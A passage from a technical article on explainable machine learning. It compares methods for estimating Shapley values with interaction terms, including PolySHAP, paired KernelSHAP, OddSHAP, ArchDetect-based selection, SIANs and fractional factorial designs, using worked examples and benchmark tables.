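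Extra terms also make the regression slower. Solving it takes on the order of $m\,d'^2+d'^3$ operations, and converting the result to Shapley values takes another $d\,d'$. For 60 features, adding all pairs raises the number of coefficients from 60 to 1,830, so the dominant term, $m\,d'^2$, grows about 930-fold. This often adds little to the total time because running the model takes longer. When each query required a run of a vision transformer, Fumagalli and colleagues found negligible differences in total time between the estimators. For small tree models, where queries are almost instant, the regression time was noticeable.

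The number of queries is the tighter limit: with 20,000, a frontier of all pairs and triples is possible only up to 49 features.

### Why a wrong term leaves no lasting bias

The damage done by {1,4} disappears once the regression includes every coalition. Fitting the running example to all 14 coalitions between the empty and the full one, with {1,4} as the only interaction term, gives these coefficients:

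- 0.75, 2, 3.5 and 1.25 for the single features
- 4.5 for {1,4}

Splitting 4.5 equally between features 1 and 4 gives 3, 2, 3.5 and 3.5, which are the exact Shapley values. But the polynomial describes the game poorly, since it leaves out both true interactions and includes a false one.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this holds for any frontier, and the reason is geometric. A game with $d$ features is a point in a space with one dimension for each coalition. The additive games with the correct total form a flat surface in that space, and the polynomials with the chosen terms form a larger flat surface that contains it. Least squares projects the game perpendicularly onto a surface, and the weights $\mu$ define what counts as perpendicular.

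Projecting the game onto the polynomials and then onto the additive games gives the same result as projecting it directly onto the additive games. Similarly, if a lamp hangs above a floor with a straight line drawn on it, the point on the line nearest to the lamp is also the point nearest to the spot directly below the lamp. The fitted polynomial and the original game therefore have the same best additive approximation and, by the theorem of Charnes and colleagues, the same Shapley values.

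Both steps of the argument depend on the weights $\mu$. A tree proxy fitted in the usual way has no such guarantee, so RegressionMSR, a method based on boosted trees, adds a correction to its estimates. Fumagalli and colleagues also point to a regression based on Möbius coefficients that converges to the Shapley values only if it includes all higher-order interactions. An older method, $k_{\mathrm{ADD}}$-SHAP, fits the same polynomials as PolySHAP but writes them in terms of Shapley interaction indices. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that $k_{\mathrm{ADD}}$-SHAP also converges for every maximum order, but they recommend PolySHAP because $k_{\mathrm{ADD}}$-SHAP fits an extra coefficient and its estimates depend on the baseline output.

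The guarantee applies to the Shapley values but not to the coefficients. A coefficient of 4.5 for two features that don't interact is harmless in a helper term, because the conversion to Shapley values corrects for it. But it would be false if shown to a user as an interaction score, and querying more coalitions wouldn't fix it.

In practice nobody queries every coalition of a large game, so the choice of terms affects accuracy. A bound from the work on LeverageSHAP describes the trade-off. If the sampler uses suitable probabilities, then with probability $1-\delta$ the fitted polynomial's weighted squared error is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the lowest error possible with the chosen terms, provided that

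$$m=O\!\left(d'\log\frac{d'}{\delta}+\frac{d'}{\epsilon\delta}\right).$$

Each new term raises $d'$ and therefore the number of queries needed. It also lowers the best possible error, by a lot if it captures a strong interaction that the frontier was missing and otherwise by almost nothing. A detector is useful if it can find the strong interactions with fewer queries than the regression would need to include every term. However, the bound is on how well the polynomial fits the game, and a better fit doesn't always give better Shapley values.

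### Paired sampling already accounts for pairs

Most KernelSHAP implementations query each sampled coalition together with its complement, which contains exactly the features the first one masks. This paired sampling improves the estimates considerably, but for years nobody could fully explain why. In 2025, Mayer and Wüthrich addressed a special case, showing that paired KernelSHAP is exact for games whose interactions involve at most two features.

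Fumagalli and colleagues prove more generally that, on the same paired coalitions, KernelSHAP gives exactly the same Shapley values as PolySHAP with every pair in its frontier, whatever interactions the game contains. This requires only enough different coalitions to determine all the pair coefficients. KernelSHAP itself needs just slightly more coalitions than features. For 60 features, paired sampling therefore has the effect of adding 1,770 terms without the queries needed to fit them.

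The column for a pair can be split into two parts:

$$x_ix_j=\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}-\frac{1}{2}\,[\text{exactly one of } i, j \text{ is on show}].$$

The first part is additive and gives each feature half of the pair's coefficient, as the conversion formula does. The second part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, because if a coalition contains exactly one of the two features, its complement contains only the other.

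Let $r$ be the regression's error on a coalition $S$ and $r'$ its error on the complement. The two coalitions have equal weights, and their squared errors can be rewritten as

$$r^2+r'^2=\tfrac12(r-r')^2+\tfrac12(r+r')^2.$$

An additive game with a fixed total assigns $S$ and its complement values that add up to $\nu(D)$, so its contributions affect only the difference $r-r'$ and not the sum $r+r'$. The second part of a pair column cancels in the difference and affects only the sum. The regression therefore splits into two separate problems, and fitting the pairs can't change the Shapley values.

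This reasoning also applies to any subset of the pairs, and results from Fumagalli and colleagues are consistent with it. For each of 14 games, they list the mean error under paired sampling when the regression includes no pairs, half the pairs and all the pairs. In 13 of the games the three errors are identical to the two digits given, and in the other they differ by one in the last digit.

This is a problem for using ArchDetect to choose helper terms, because it ranks pairs, and with paired sampling no pair can improve a Shapley estimate by itself. A list of pairs can still be useful if it helps identify the right triples.

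### Only the odd part of a game matters

In their paper on OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues trace the effect of paired sampling to a property of the Shapley value itself. Any game is the sum of an odd and an even part:

$$\nu_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{\nu(S)-\nu(D\setminus S)}{2},\qquad \nu_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{\nu(S)+\nu(D\setminus S)}{2}.$$

Replacing a coalition with its complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. The even part has a Shapley value of zero for every feature.

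This is because feature $i$'s credits cancel when the features are revealed in some order and then in the reverse order. If $i$ joins the coalition $S$ in the first order, its credit is $\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)$. In the reverse order, it joins the features that came after it in the first, so its credit is $\nu(D\setminus S)-\nu(D\setminus(S\cup\{i\}))$. In an even game, this equals $\nu(S)-\nu(S\cup\{i\})$, which is minus the first credit. Every order has a reverse, so the credits average to zero.

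Fourier terms separate the two parts cleanly. A parity function on an odd number of features is an odd game, and one on an even number is an even game. This is why only the Fourier coefficients of odd order enter the Shapley values:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

For feature 3 of the running example, this gives $-2\,(-1.625-0.375/3)=3.5$. The Shapley values depend on five of the game's ten non-zero Fourier coefficients, namely those of the four single features and the triple.

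Paired sampling makes a regression fit the odd and even parts independently if the frontier lets it represent them separately, as a frontier of all sets up to a given order does. Raising the order from 1 to 2, or from 3 to 4, adds only even Fourier terms. In their PolySHAP experiments, Fumagalli and colleagues noticed that paired regressions of order 3 and order 4 gave the same estimates, and they conjectured that this held for every odd order and the next even one. OddSHAP, a later paper by Fumagalli and colleagues, proves the conjecture.

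The running example shows which terms are worth including in the regression. Suppose we sample the four single-feature coalitions and their complements, which takes eight queries.

| Terms added | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ | $\phi_4$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.125 | 2.125 | 3.625 | 3.125 | 0.047 |
| {3,4} | 3.125 | 2.125 | 3.625 | 3.125 | 0.047 |
| {1,2,3} | 2.94 | 1.94 | 3.44 | 3.69 | 0.012 |
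| {1,2,3}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The pair {3,4} has the strongest interaction in the game under every measure, but adding it to the regression does not change the estimates. Adding the triple, which has a weaker interaction, reduces the error to a quarter, and adding its three pairs as well makes the estimates exact.

The three pairs help here even though pairs have no effect without a triple. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ contains both odd and even Fourier terms. Without the pairs, a single coefficient has to fit both, and the even part of $5x_3x_4$ raises the triple's coefficient from 3 to 4.54. With the pairs in the frontier, the regression can adjust the even part separately. Anyone adding a triple to PolySHAP should probably add its pairs too. OddSHAP avoids the extra columns by using odd-order Fourier terms instead of products.

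### What PolySHAP gained from pairs

Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 games with 8 to 101 features, using 30 random predictions for each. The tabular games used random forests. The others used either image classifiers, with patches or superpixels as features, or a DistilBERT model that rated excerpts of film reviews. They could compute the exact Shapley values for every game, either by querying all coalitions or with an algorithm for trees.

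The table shows the mean squared error for five of the games. The first three error columns come from coalitions sampled without their complements, and the last comes from KernelSHAP with paired sampling.

| Game | Features | KernelSHAP | Half the pairs | All pairs | Paired KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, reviews | 14 | $1.5\times10^{-4}$ | $8.0\times10^{-5}$ | $5.3\times10^{-5}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ |
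| Estate, house prices | 15 | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ | $7.9\times10^{-5}$ | $2.7\times10^{-5}$ | $5.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| IL60, synthetic | 60 | $1.8\times10^{-4}$ | $7.3\times10^{-5}$ | $1.1\times10^{-4}$ | $4.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| NHANES, health survey | 79 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.24 | 0.0026 |
| Crime, communities | 101 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.57 |

Without paired sampling, including half the pairs reduced the error in all five games. Including all pairs reduced it further in the two small games, but gave larger errors than including half in the three large ones. On NHANES, the error with all pairs was 20 times as large as KernelSHAP's. That game has 3,160 single features and pairs, and the budget was 3,174 queries, so the regression had barely one observation per coefficient. The NHANES result contradicts Fumagalli and colleagues' claim that adding any number of interactions improves the estimates.

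The last column also shows a limit of the theorem on paired sampling. The two regressions agree when they use the same paired coalitions, but the sampler can also draw every coalition independently. On DistilBERT and Estate, PolySHAP with all pairs and independent coalitions had about half the error of paired KernelSHAP. This may be partly because a coalition and its complement provide only one equation for the odd part, so pairing halves the number of useful observations. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge in their OddSHAP paper that, for this reason, paired sampling isn't guaranteed to be more accurate. Paired KernelSHAP was clearly better in the three largest games, and it needs no list of pairs.

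### Larger gains from triples

With paired sampling, triples are the lowest-order interaction terms that can improve the estimates. Every frontier in this table includes all the pairs, with the triples added to them.

| Game | Features | Paired KernelSHAP | Half the triples | All triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, random forest | 8 | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ | $4.1\times10^{-6}$ | $4.0\times10^{-8}$ |
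| Adult, random forest | 14 | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | $6.5\times10^{-8}$ | $1.9\times10^{-9}$ |
| Estate, random forest | 15 | $5.2\times10^{-5}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $2.7\times10^{-8}$ |
| Cancer, random forest | 30 | $5.5\times10^{-7}$ | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ | $3.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| ViT9, images | 9 | $3.3\times10^{-5}$ | $2.7\times10^{-5}$ | $2.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| ResNet18, images | 14 | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | $9.1\times10^{-6}$ | $6.9\times10^{-6}$ |
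| DistilBERT, reviews | 14 | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | $5.3\times10^{-5}$ | $7.5\times10^{-5}$ |

The largest gains were on random forests with few features, where including all triples reduced the error by a factor of about 60 on Adult, 140 on Housing and 1,900 on Estate. On the neural networks, the error fell by a factor of less than three at best. In their OddSHAP paper, Fumagalli and colleagues reran order-3 PolySHAP with about 100 queries per feature. Its error was about a thousandth of LeverageSHAP's on Estate, but slightly higher than LeverageSHAP's on DistilBERT and a 16-patch vision transformer. They also measured the Fourier coefficients of these games and found that interactions among more than five features were negligible in the tree models but substantial in the two networks. Triples would then capture most of what matters in a tree model but much less in a network.

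On Cancer, including half the triples made the error almost four times as large. The budget of 4,749 queries covered about 2,370 pairs of a coalition and its complement, and each pair gives one equation for the odd part. Half the triples (2,030) and the 30 single features make 2,060 unknowns, only slightly fewer than the equations, which probably made the coefficients very sensitive to the sample. With all 4,060 triples, there are too few equations to determine the odd coefficients, so the low error in that column depends on which of the many solutions the solver returns.

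In games with 60 or more features, where the budget is too small for most triples, Fumagalli and colleagues added $d\log\binom{d}{3}$ of them. With natural logarithms, that is about 630 triples for 60 features and 1,210 for 101. They describe the improvements as modest. In these games, PolySHAP was good at identifying the five features with the largest Shapley values, but other estimators were clearly better at ranking all the features. Fumagalli and colleagues suspect that the difference comes mainly from features with small Shapley values.

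Choosing the right triples should matter most in these games, because the frontier can hold only one or two in every hundred. Fumagalli and colleagues do not explain, in the paper or its appendix, how they chose the triples for a partly filled frontier. Their definition requires only that all the lower-order terms come first, and does not mention interaction strength. They leave testing the detection method of Tsang and colleagues to future work, along with using the known structure of graph-shaped inputs, so their results give no direct evidence of how much a detector would help. On Estate, including half the triples reduced the error by a factor of five and including all of them reduced it by a factor of 1,900, so the omitted half must have contained interactions that mattered.

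## From interaction scores to a list of terms

Turning a detector's ranking into a list of regression terms requires deciding how far down the ranking to go and how many features an interaction may have. Fumagalli and colleagues fill PolySHAP's frontier from the lowest order upwards, because the features in a small set appear together in more coalitions and the set's coefficient is less sensitive to noise. This rule puts pairs before triples, but it doesn't determine which triples to include when there is room for only some of them.

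### Where to cut the ranking

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. With ArchDetect's scores for the running example, a threshold of 1 admits four pairs and a threshold of 5 admits only {3,4}. An additive game correctly gives an empty list. But the scores depend on the units of the model's output. If the output is a percentage instead of a fraction, every score becomes 10,000 times larger, so a threshold that suits one model can be useless for another.

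Keeping the top $k$ interactions avoids the problem of units, but it always returns $k$ interactions, even if the game has none. ArchDetect's top three pairs for text and top five for images suit a display that people have to read, whereas a regression can use hundreds of terms.

For a regression, the query budget gives a reasonable length for the list. If each unknown needs about ten queries, 20,000 queries can support 2,000 unknowns. After one unknown for each of 60 features, 1,940 remain for interactions. Choosing which interactions to include still requires a ranking.

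Heredity reduces the number of candidate terms. Statisticians have long used it to choose pairs. Under strong heredity, a pair may enter a model only if both of its features have effects of their own, and under weak heredity one is enough. The same idea extends to triples, which qualify only if all three of their pairs score highly. Sixty features have 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples, but if 100 of the pairs score highly enough, at most 400 triples qualify.

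### Growing a list with Sparse Interaction Additive Networks

Enouen and Liu combine a threshold with heredity in Sparse Interaction Additive Networks, or SIANs. A SIAN is a prediction model, not a way to estimate Shapley values. It adds up the outputs of many small neural networks, each of which sees only one feature or one interacting set. Training a small network for every possible set would take too long, so Enouen and Liu first select the sets:

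1. Train an ordinary neural network on the data.
2. Score each single feature with an extended version of ArchDetect, averaging the scores over a validation set. For a set of any size, the score is the squared discrete derivative, averaged over the full and empty contexts.
3. Keep the sets that score above a threshold $\theta$.
4. Form candidates with one more feature. A candidate qualifies for scoring if more than a share $\tau$ of its subsets passed the threshold.
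5. Score these candidates, and repeat until the sets reach a maximum order $K$.

Enouen and Liu set $\tau$ to 0.5 in all their experiments and chose $\theta$ from a handful of values by validation.

In the running example, we set $\theta=1$ and count only the subsets with one feature fewer. All four single features pass, so all six pairs become candidates, and four of them pass. Among the triples, {1,2,3} has three passing pairs, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4} have two each, and {1,2,4} has one. The procedure therefore scores only the first three triples, which get 9, 0 and 0. The final list contains the four single features, four pairs and the triple {1,2,3}. These are exactly the nine non-empty sets with non-zero Fourier coefficients.

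Enouen and Liu prove that this works in general if the scores are exact averages over all contexts. The procedure then returns every set with a non-zero Fourier coefficient, together with all of its subsets. Up to scaling, the score of a set $S$ is then the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all sets that contain $S$, as shown earlier. Removing a feature from $S$ can only add terms to this sum, so a subset of $S$ never scores lower than $S$. If a triple passes a threshold, its pairs must pass too, so the heredity requirement never excludes a set that passes.

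One reason this guarantee weakens in practice is that raw discrete derivatives grow with the order of the set, which can reverse the ranking. In the running example, the triple scores 9 and each of its pairs scores 4.5. With $\theta=5$ the pairs fail, so the procedure would never consider the triple, although it would have passed. Dividing each score by $4^{|S|}$ fixes this, giving about 0.14 for the triple and 0.28 for each pair.

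Using only two contexts can also make the procedure miss interactions among three features. In the earlier example $x_1x_2(1-x_3)(1-x_4)$, ArchDetect detects only the pairs {1,2} and {3,4}. Each triple contains just one of these pairs, so with $\tau=0.5$ the procedure tests none of the four triples, although each would score 0.5.

The table shows test results for different maximum orders. The results are mean squared error for the first five datasets (lower is better) and AUC for the last two (higher is better).

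| Dataset | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bike sharing | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California housing | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Song year | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Higgs boson | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |
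| Hospital mortality | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |

A short list of terms was often enough. The order-2 model for hospital mortality uses 45 small networks, although its 30 features give 465 possible terms, counting single features and pairs. In the bike-sharing data, adding pairs reduced the error by two thirds, mostly through the interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day. More terms can also make a model worse, as with appliance energy use, where the model with no interactions was the best.

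SIANs had an average rank of 3.00 among eight kinds of model, ahead of the ordinary network at 3.86. The 3.00 appears to use whichever maximum order did best on each dataset's test data. With a maximum order of 5 on every dataset, the published results give SIANs an average rank of about 3.3, still the best of the eight.

On the song year and Higgs boson datasets, the ordinary network beat every SIAN. Enouen and Liu conclude that interactions among more than five features must matter there. Alternatively, the threshold may have removed useful smaller interactions, or the small networks may have been too small to fit them. The ordinary network has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, while each small network has hidden layers of 16, 12 and 8.

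Enouen and Liu also used the procedure to choose triples for NODE-GAM, an additive model built from decision trees that normally includes no interactions larger than pairs. Adding the triples reduced its error by 21% on California housing and 5% on wine quality. Enouen and Liu did not compare their selected sets with random sets of the same number and size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the selection.

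### From pairs to triples

SIANs benefit directly from good pairs, but a Shapley regression with paired sampling does not because, as explained earlier, only interactions with an odd number of features can improve its estimates. A pair detector can still help the regression by identifying useful triples, as the derivation below shows. This derivation follows from the definitions of the Möbius and Fourier coefficients and does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

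ArchDetect squares and averages each pair's two discrete derivatives, but subtracting one from the other gives different information. With all other features masked, the derivative is the pair's own Möbius coefficient, $a(\{i,j\})$. With all other features on show, it is the sum of the coefficients of every set that contains the pair. The difference is therefore

$$G_{ij}=\Delta_{ij}\nu(D\setminus\{i,j\})-\Delta_{ij}\nu(\emptyset)=\sum_{T\supsetneq\{i,j\}}a(T),$$

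the sum over all *larger* sets containing the pair. In the running example, it separates the pairs that belong to a triple from the one that does not:

| Pair | Empty context | Full context | ArchDetect score | Difference $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3,4} | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| {1,3} | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| {1,4}, {2,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair {3,4} has by far the highest score but doesn't lead to a useful triple. The three pairs with a score of 4.5 all lead to {1,2,3}, the triple that made the Shapley estimates more accurate.

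The Fourier form shows why the difference is the right quantity for paired sampling. For a set $T$ that contains both features, the parity function has a discrete derivative of 4 in the empty context. In the full context, it is 4 if $T$ has an even number of features and −4 if the number is odd. Subtracting removes all the even terms:

$$G_{ij}=-8\sum_{\substack{T\supsetneq\{i,j\}\\|T|\text{ odd}}}F(T).$$

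For {1,2}, this is −8 × (−0.375) = 3. ArchDetect's score itself splits into an even and an odd part:

$$A_{ij}=\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}\nu(D\setminus\{i,j\})+\Delta_{ij}\nu(\emptyset)}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{G_{ij}}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first square contains only even-order Fourier terms and the second only odd-order ones. The 25 for {3,4} comes entirely from even-order terms, while even-order and odd-order terms each contribute 2.25 to the 4.5 for {1,2}. To choose helper terms for a paired regression, it is therefore better to rank pairs by the size of $G$ than by ArchDetect's score, and doing so needs no extra queries.

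One way to choose candidate triples is to require a large difference for all three pairs in the triple. Checking each candidate then takes only two more queries, one with only its three features unmasked and one with only those three masked, because ArchDetect has already queried every other coalition needed for the triple's discrete derivative in the two contexts. Testing 400 candidates would take 800 queries, compared with 68,440 for all the triples of 60 features. The average of a triple's two derivatives contains only odd-order Fourier terms, so it is a suitable final score.

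Since $G$ is a sum, positive and negative interactions can cancel, which can make this approach miss terms. In the game $3x_1x_2x_3-3x_1x_2x_4$, the difference is zero for {1,2}, so requiring all three pairs would miss both triples. Accepting two out of three would find them but would also add more false candidates. The approach can also produce too many candidates. In a product of 20 features, all 190 pairs have a difference of 1, so all 1,140 triples become candidates. Each has a Fourier coefficient of about one millionth, so few are likely to help much individually.

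### Reusing the detector's queries

ArchDetect's coalitions already come in complementary pairs. The coalition that contains only features $i$ and $j$ is the complement of the one that masks only those two, and the same holds for single features. A paired regression can therefore use all of them if it weights them as coalitions that were certain to be queried.

The remaining drawback is that running detection first spreads queries less evenly across coalition sizes. With 60 features and 20,000 queries, the usual scheme queries every coalition with one feature shown or one masked, then splits the rest evenly among the sizes in between, about 349 each. If ArchDetect runs first, it uses 1,770 queries on coalitions with two features shown and another 1,770 on those with two masked. The sizes from 3 to 57 then get about 297 each, a fairly small drop of 15%. With 101 features, the drop is much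 larger, from 202 to 101, or 50%.

It is unclear whether this would improve Shapley estimates in practice. Neither the main text of the PolySHAP paper nor the OddSHAP paper reports a test of ArchDetect as the selector. SIANs are the closest precedent, but they use ArchDetect to choose terms for a prediction model.

### OddSHAP

OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues introduced in February 2026, finds odd-order interactions without testing pairs first. It uses the same queries for detection and regression:

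1. **Sample.** Draw $m$ coalitions in complementary pairs, giving each coalition size the same chance, and run the model on them.
2. **Fit trees.** Fit gradient boosted trees to the outputs. The default is 100 trees with a maximum depth of 10.
3. **Select terms.** Use ProxySPEX to extract the trees' Fourier coefficients, and keep the largest ones whose sets have an odd number of features, three or more. The list contains $\lceil m/\eta\rceil-d$ interactions, where $\eta$ is the number of queries per unknown. The default is 10.
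4. **Fit the regression.** Estimate the Fourier coefficients of the single features and selected interactions from the model's original outputs, then convert them to Shapley values.

The regression fits the odd part of the game, using one value for each pair of a coalition and its complement. This removes the even terms before fitting and halves the number of rows. If $\nu(\emptyset)=0$, the regression constrains the odd coefficients to sum to $-\nu(D)/2$, so that the Shapley values sum to $\nu(D)$.

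In the running example, suppose OddSHAP queries the four single-feature coalitions and their complements, and selects the triple {1,2,3}. The odd parts for features 1 to 4 are −2.5, −3.5, −2 and −2.5, and the five coefficients must sum to −6. These five equations give a coefficient of −0.375 for the triple and the exact Shapley values of 3, 2, 3.5 and 3.5. PolySHAP needed four interaction columns to get the same result from the same eight queries.

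With fewer than ten queries per feature (fewer than 600 for 60 features), the budget is too small under this rule even for the single-feature terms. OddSHAP then skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees. These values are stable because of the trees' built-in regularisation, but they lack the regression's convergence guarantee.

### How OddSHAP compares with other estimators

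Fumagalli and colleagues tested 11 estimators on eight games, with 30 predictions each. The table gives the mean squared error of five of them at about 100 queries per feature. LeverageSHAP is OddSHAP without interactions. The fractional factorial design uses a fixed set of coalitions. A dash means the paper gives no result at this budget.

| Game | Features | LeverageSHAP | PolySHAP, order 3 | RegressionMSR | Fractional factorial design | OddSHAP |
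|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, reviews | 14 | $7.7\times10^{-5}$ | $8.0\times10^{-5}$ | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ | $1.6\times10^{-3}$ | $4.6\times10^{-5}$ |
| Estate, house prices | 15 | $3.4\times10^{-4}$ | $3.2\times10^{-7}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | $5.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| ViT16, images | 16 | $3.5\times10^{-5}$ | $3.8\times10^{-5}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $5.3\times10^{-4}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |
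| Cancer, diagnosis | 30 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $4.0\times10^{-5}$ | $3.0\times10^{-4}$ | $6.4\times10^{-7}$ | $4.2\times10^{-6}$ |
| IL60, synthetic | 60 | $2.6\times10^{-5}$ | – | $9.7\times10^{-6}$ | – | $1.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| CG60, synthetic | 60 | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | – | $7.6\times10^{-5}$ | – | $6.2\times10^{-6}$ |
| NHANES, health survey | 79 | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | – | $2.4\times10^{-4}$ | – | $5.8\times10^{-5}$ |
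| Crime, communities | 101 | 0.75 | – | 0.56 | – | 0.13 |

OddSHAP was the most accurate in the four largest games and came second in the other four, for an average rank of 1.50. RegressionMSR had the next-best average rank, 2.62. It came first on both neural networks, while PolySHAP came first on Estate and the fractional factorial design came first on Cancer.

The four games that OddSHAP won all explain tree models, and OddSHAP also uses trees to select its terms. Fumagalli and colleagues similarly wrote in their PolySHAP paper that tree-based games give RegressionMSR an inherent advantage. The largest neural-network game had only 16 features, so these results don't show whether OddSHAP would also win on a network with 60 or 100 features.

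The benchmark also includes the Shapley values taken directly from the trees. Their error was 3.5 to 100 times as large as OddSHAP's, and in seven of the eight games it was larger than that of LeverageSHAP, which uses no interactions. The trees were therefore good at choosing terms even though they estimated the Shapley values poorly. A rough ranking from another detector may also be enough if a regression estimates the coefficients afterwards.

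### How many terms to include

Fumagalli and colleagues varied the length of the list at a fixed budget of 10,000 queries. With ten queries per unknown, or about 1,000 terms, the error was at least 6 times lower than without interactions in every game, and 62 times lower on Cancer. They left Estate out of the main comparison because its improvements were too large for the plot. For DistilBERT, 10,000 queries cover 61% of all coalitions, so the result for that game is weak evidence of how the method performs on tight budgets.

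Longer lists eventually made the estimates worse. The regression overfitted at two queries per unknown, which is unsurprising because 10,000 paired queries then give 5,000 equations for 5,000 unknowns. The default of ten queries per unknown gives five equations per unknown. PolySHAP's poor result on Cancer with half the triples, described earlier, came from a regression with only 1.15 equations per unknown.

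Running time also limits the list. The number of terms grows with the query budget, so the time for the regression grows with the cube of that budget. Above 10,000 queries, the regression accounted for nearly all of OddSHAP's own running time, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of terms for larger budgets. The regression time matters less when the model is slow, but OddSHAP kept its lead even when they assumed that each query took only a thousandth of a second.

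In another test, they selected the largest interactions of any order instead of only the odd ones. With paired sampling, the any-order list was slightly less accurate, because even-order terms took up places without changing the Shapley values. Without paired sampling, both lists were less accurate, and the odd-only list was the worse of the two. Leaving out even terms therefore works only if the sampling also removes them from the outputs.

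The tree settings mattered little as long as the trees could represent the relevant interactions. Accuracy was lower at maximum depths of 1 and 2 but changed little from depth 5 upwards. A tree of depth 2 can't contain an interaction among three features, so at that depth OddSHAP has no odd interactions to select.

### Choosing the orders in advance

Another option is to skip detection and decide beforehand which interaction orders to ignore, as experimenters have long done. A full factorial experiment tests every combination of settings. A fractional factorial design tests only some of them and leaves some higher-order interactions unestimated, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains. Experimenters traditionally use knowledge of the subject to decide which interactions to omit.

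In *Fast approximation of Shapley values through fractional factorial designs*, Zhou, Mee and colleagues (2025) treat each feature as a factor with two settings, shown and masked, and each coalition as one run of an experiment. Under certain conditions, their design gives exact Shapley values for $d$ features from fewer than $4d^2-4$ coalitions. That limit is 3,596 for 30 features, 14,396 for 60 and 40,800 for 101.

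The version that Fumagalli and colleagues tested assumes that all interactions among five or more features are zero. Even-order terms don't affect the Shapley values, so only single features and triples remain. This works very well on tree models. With similar budgets, the design beat OddSHAP on Estate, Cancer and both synthetic games, and was about as accurate on NHANES and Crime. OddSHAP's lower error on Estate in the table probably reflects a larger budget, since OddSHAP had 1,722 queries and the design needs fewer than 896 for 15 features.

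On the neural networks, the design did much worse than ignoring interactions, with an error about 21 times that of LeverageSHAP on DistilBERT and 15 times on ViT16. Zhou and colleagues also propose a correction that uses additional queries to reduce the bias. The correction lowered the error on ViT16 to $6.8\times10^{-5}$, still about twice that of LeverageSHAP, but generally made the results worse on the other games.

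The failure fits the earlier finding that high-order interactions are negligible in the tree models but substantial in these two networks. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated the Fourier coefficients for that comparison using SPEX with 100,000 queries per game. SPEX may have missed some of the networks' many small coefficients, in which case the actual contrast with the trees would be stronger.

OddSHAP can select interactions of higher odd orders, but its lists for the two networks were short, with 130 interactions for DistilBERT and 155 for ViT16 at about 100 queries per feature. That may be why interactions helped least on these networks, where they reduced LeverageSHAP's error by factors of 1.7 and 2.7. If the effect is spread over thousands of small high-order terms, lists this short can't include enough of them, even with perfect detection.

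## Choosing which interactions to score and report

When interaction scores are themselves the result, an error in one of them reaches the user directly, unlike an error in a helper term. The scores can still be worth showing. For example, *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) explains one prediction from a model of Californian house prices. The Shapley values suggest that the property's longitude and latitude each raise the price. Once the explanation includes pairs, the positive effect of latitude disappears. The combination of the two, which places the property in San Francisco, raises the price.

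A list of every interaction is too long to read. In an example from *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024), explaining a bike-rental prediction by scoring all subsets of ten features produces 751 non-zero scores.

### The noise and cost of scoring every interaction

The older way to estimate interaction scores is to sample random orders of the features. Each order helps estimate the Shapley interaction index only for pairs of features that are adjacent in it, so with 60 features, each order updates 59 of the 1,770 pair scores.

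Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, found a way to update every score with every query. The output for a coalition $T$ appears in the discrete derivative of a set $S$ in exactly one context, the one that shows the features of $T$ outside $S$. Collecting the terms by coalition instead of by context gives, for a game with $\nu(\emptyset)=0$,

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq D}\frac{(-1)^{|S\setminus T|}}{(d-|S|+1)\binom{d-|S|}{|T\setminus S|}}\,\nu(T).$$

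Each interaction score is a weighted sum of model outputs. Only the weights depend on $S$, the set of features being scored, so one model output contributes to all the scores. SHAP-IQ queries all the very small and very large coalitions, samples from the rest, and averages the weighted outputs. The estimates are unbiased, and the same approach works for any index that is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives.

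Sampled estimates of interactions can be very noisy, however. An interaction is often a small difference between large outputs, and the variance of each estimate grows with the square of those outputs. In the running example, the pair {1,2} has an interaction index of 1.5. If we sample a coalition size uniformly and then a coalition of that size, an estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of 23. Reducing this to 0.5 would take about 2,100 draws, although the game has only 16 coalitions.

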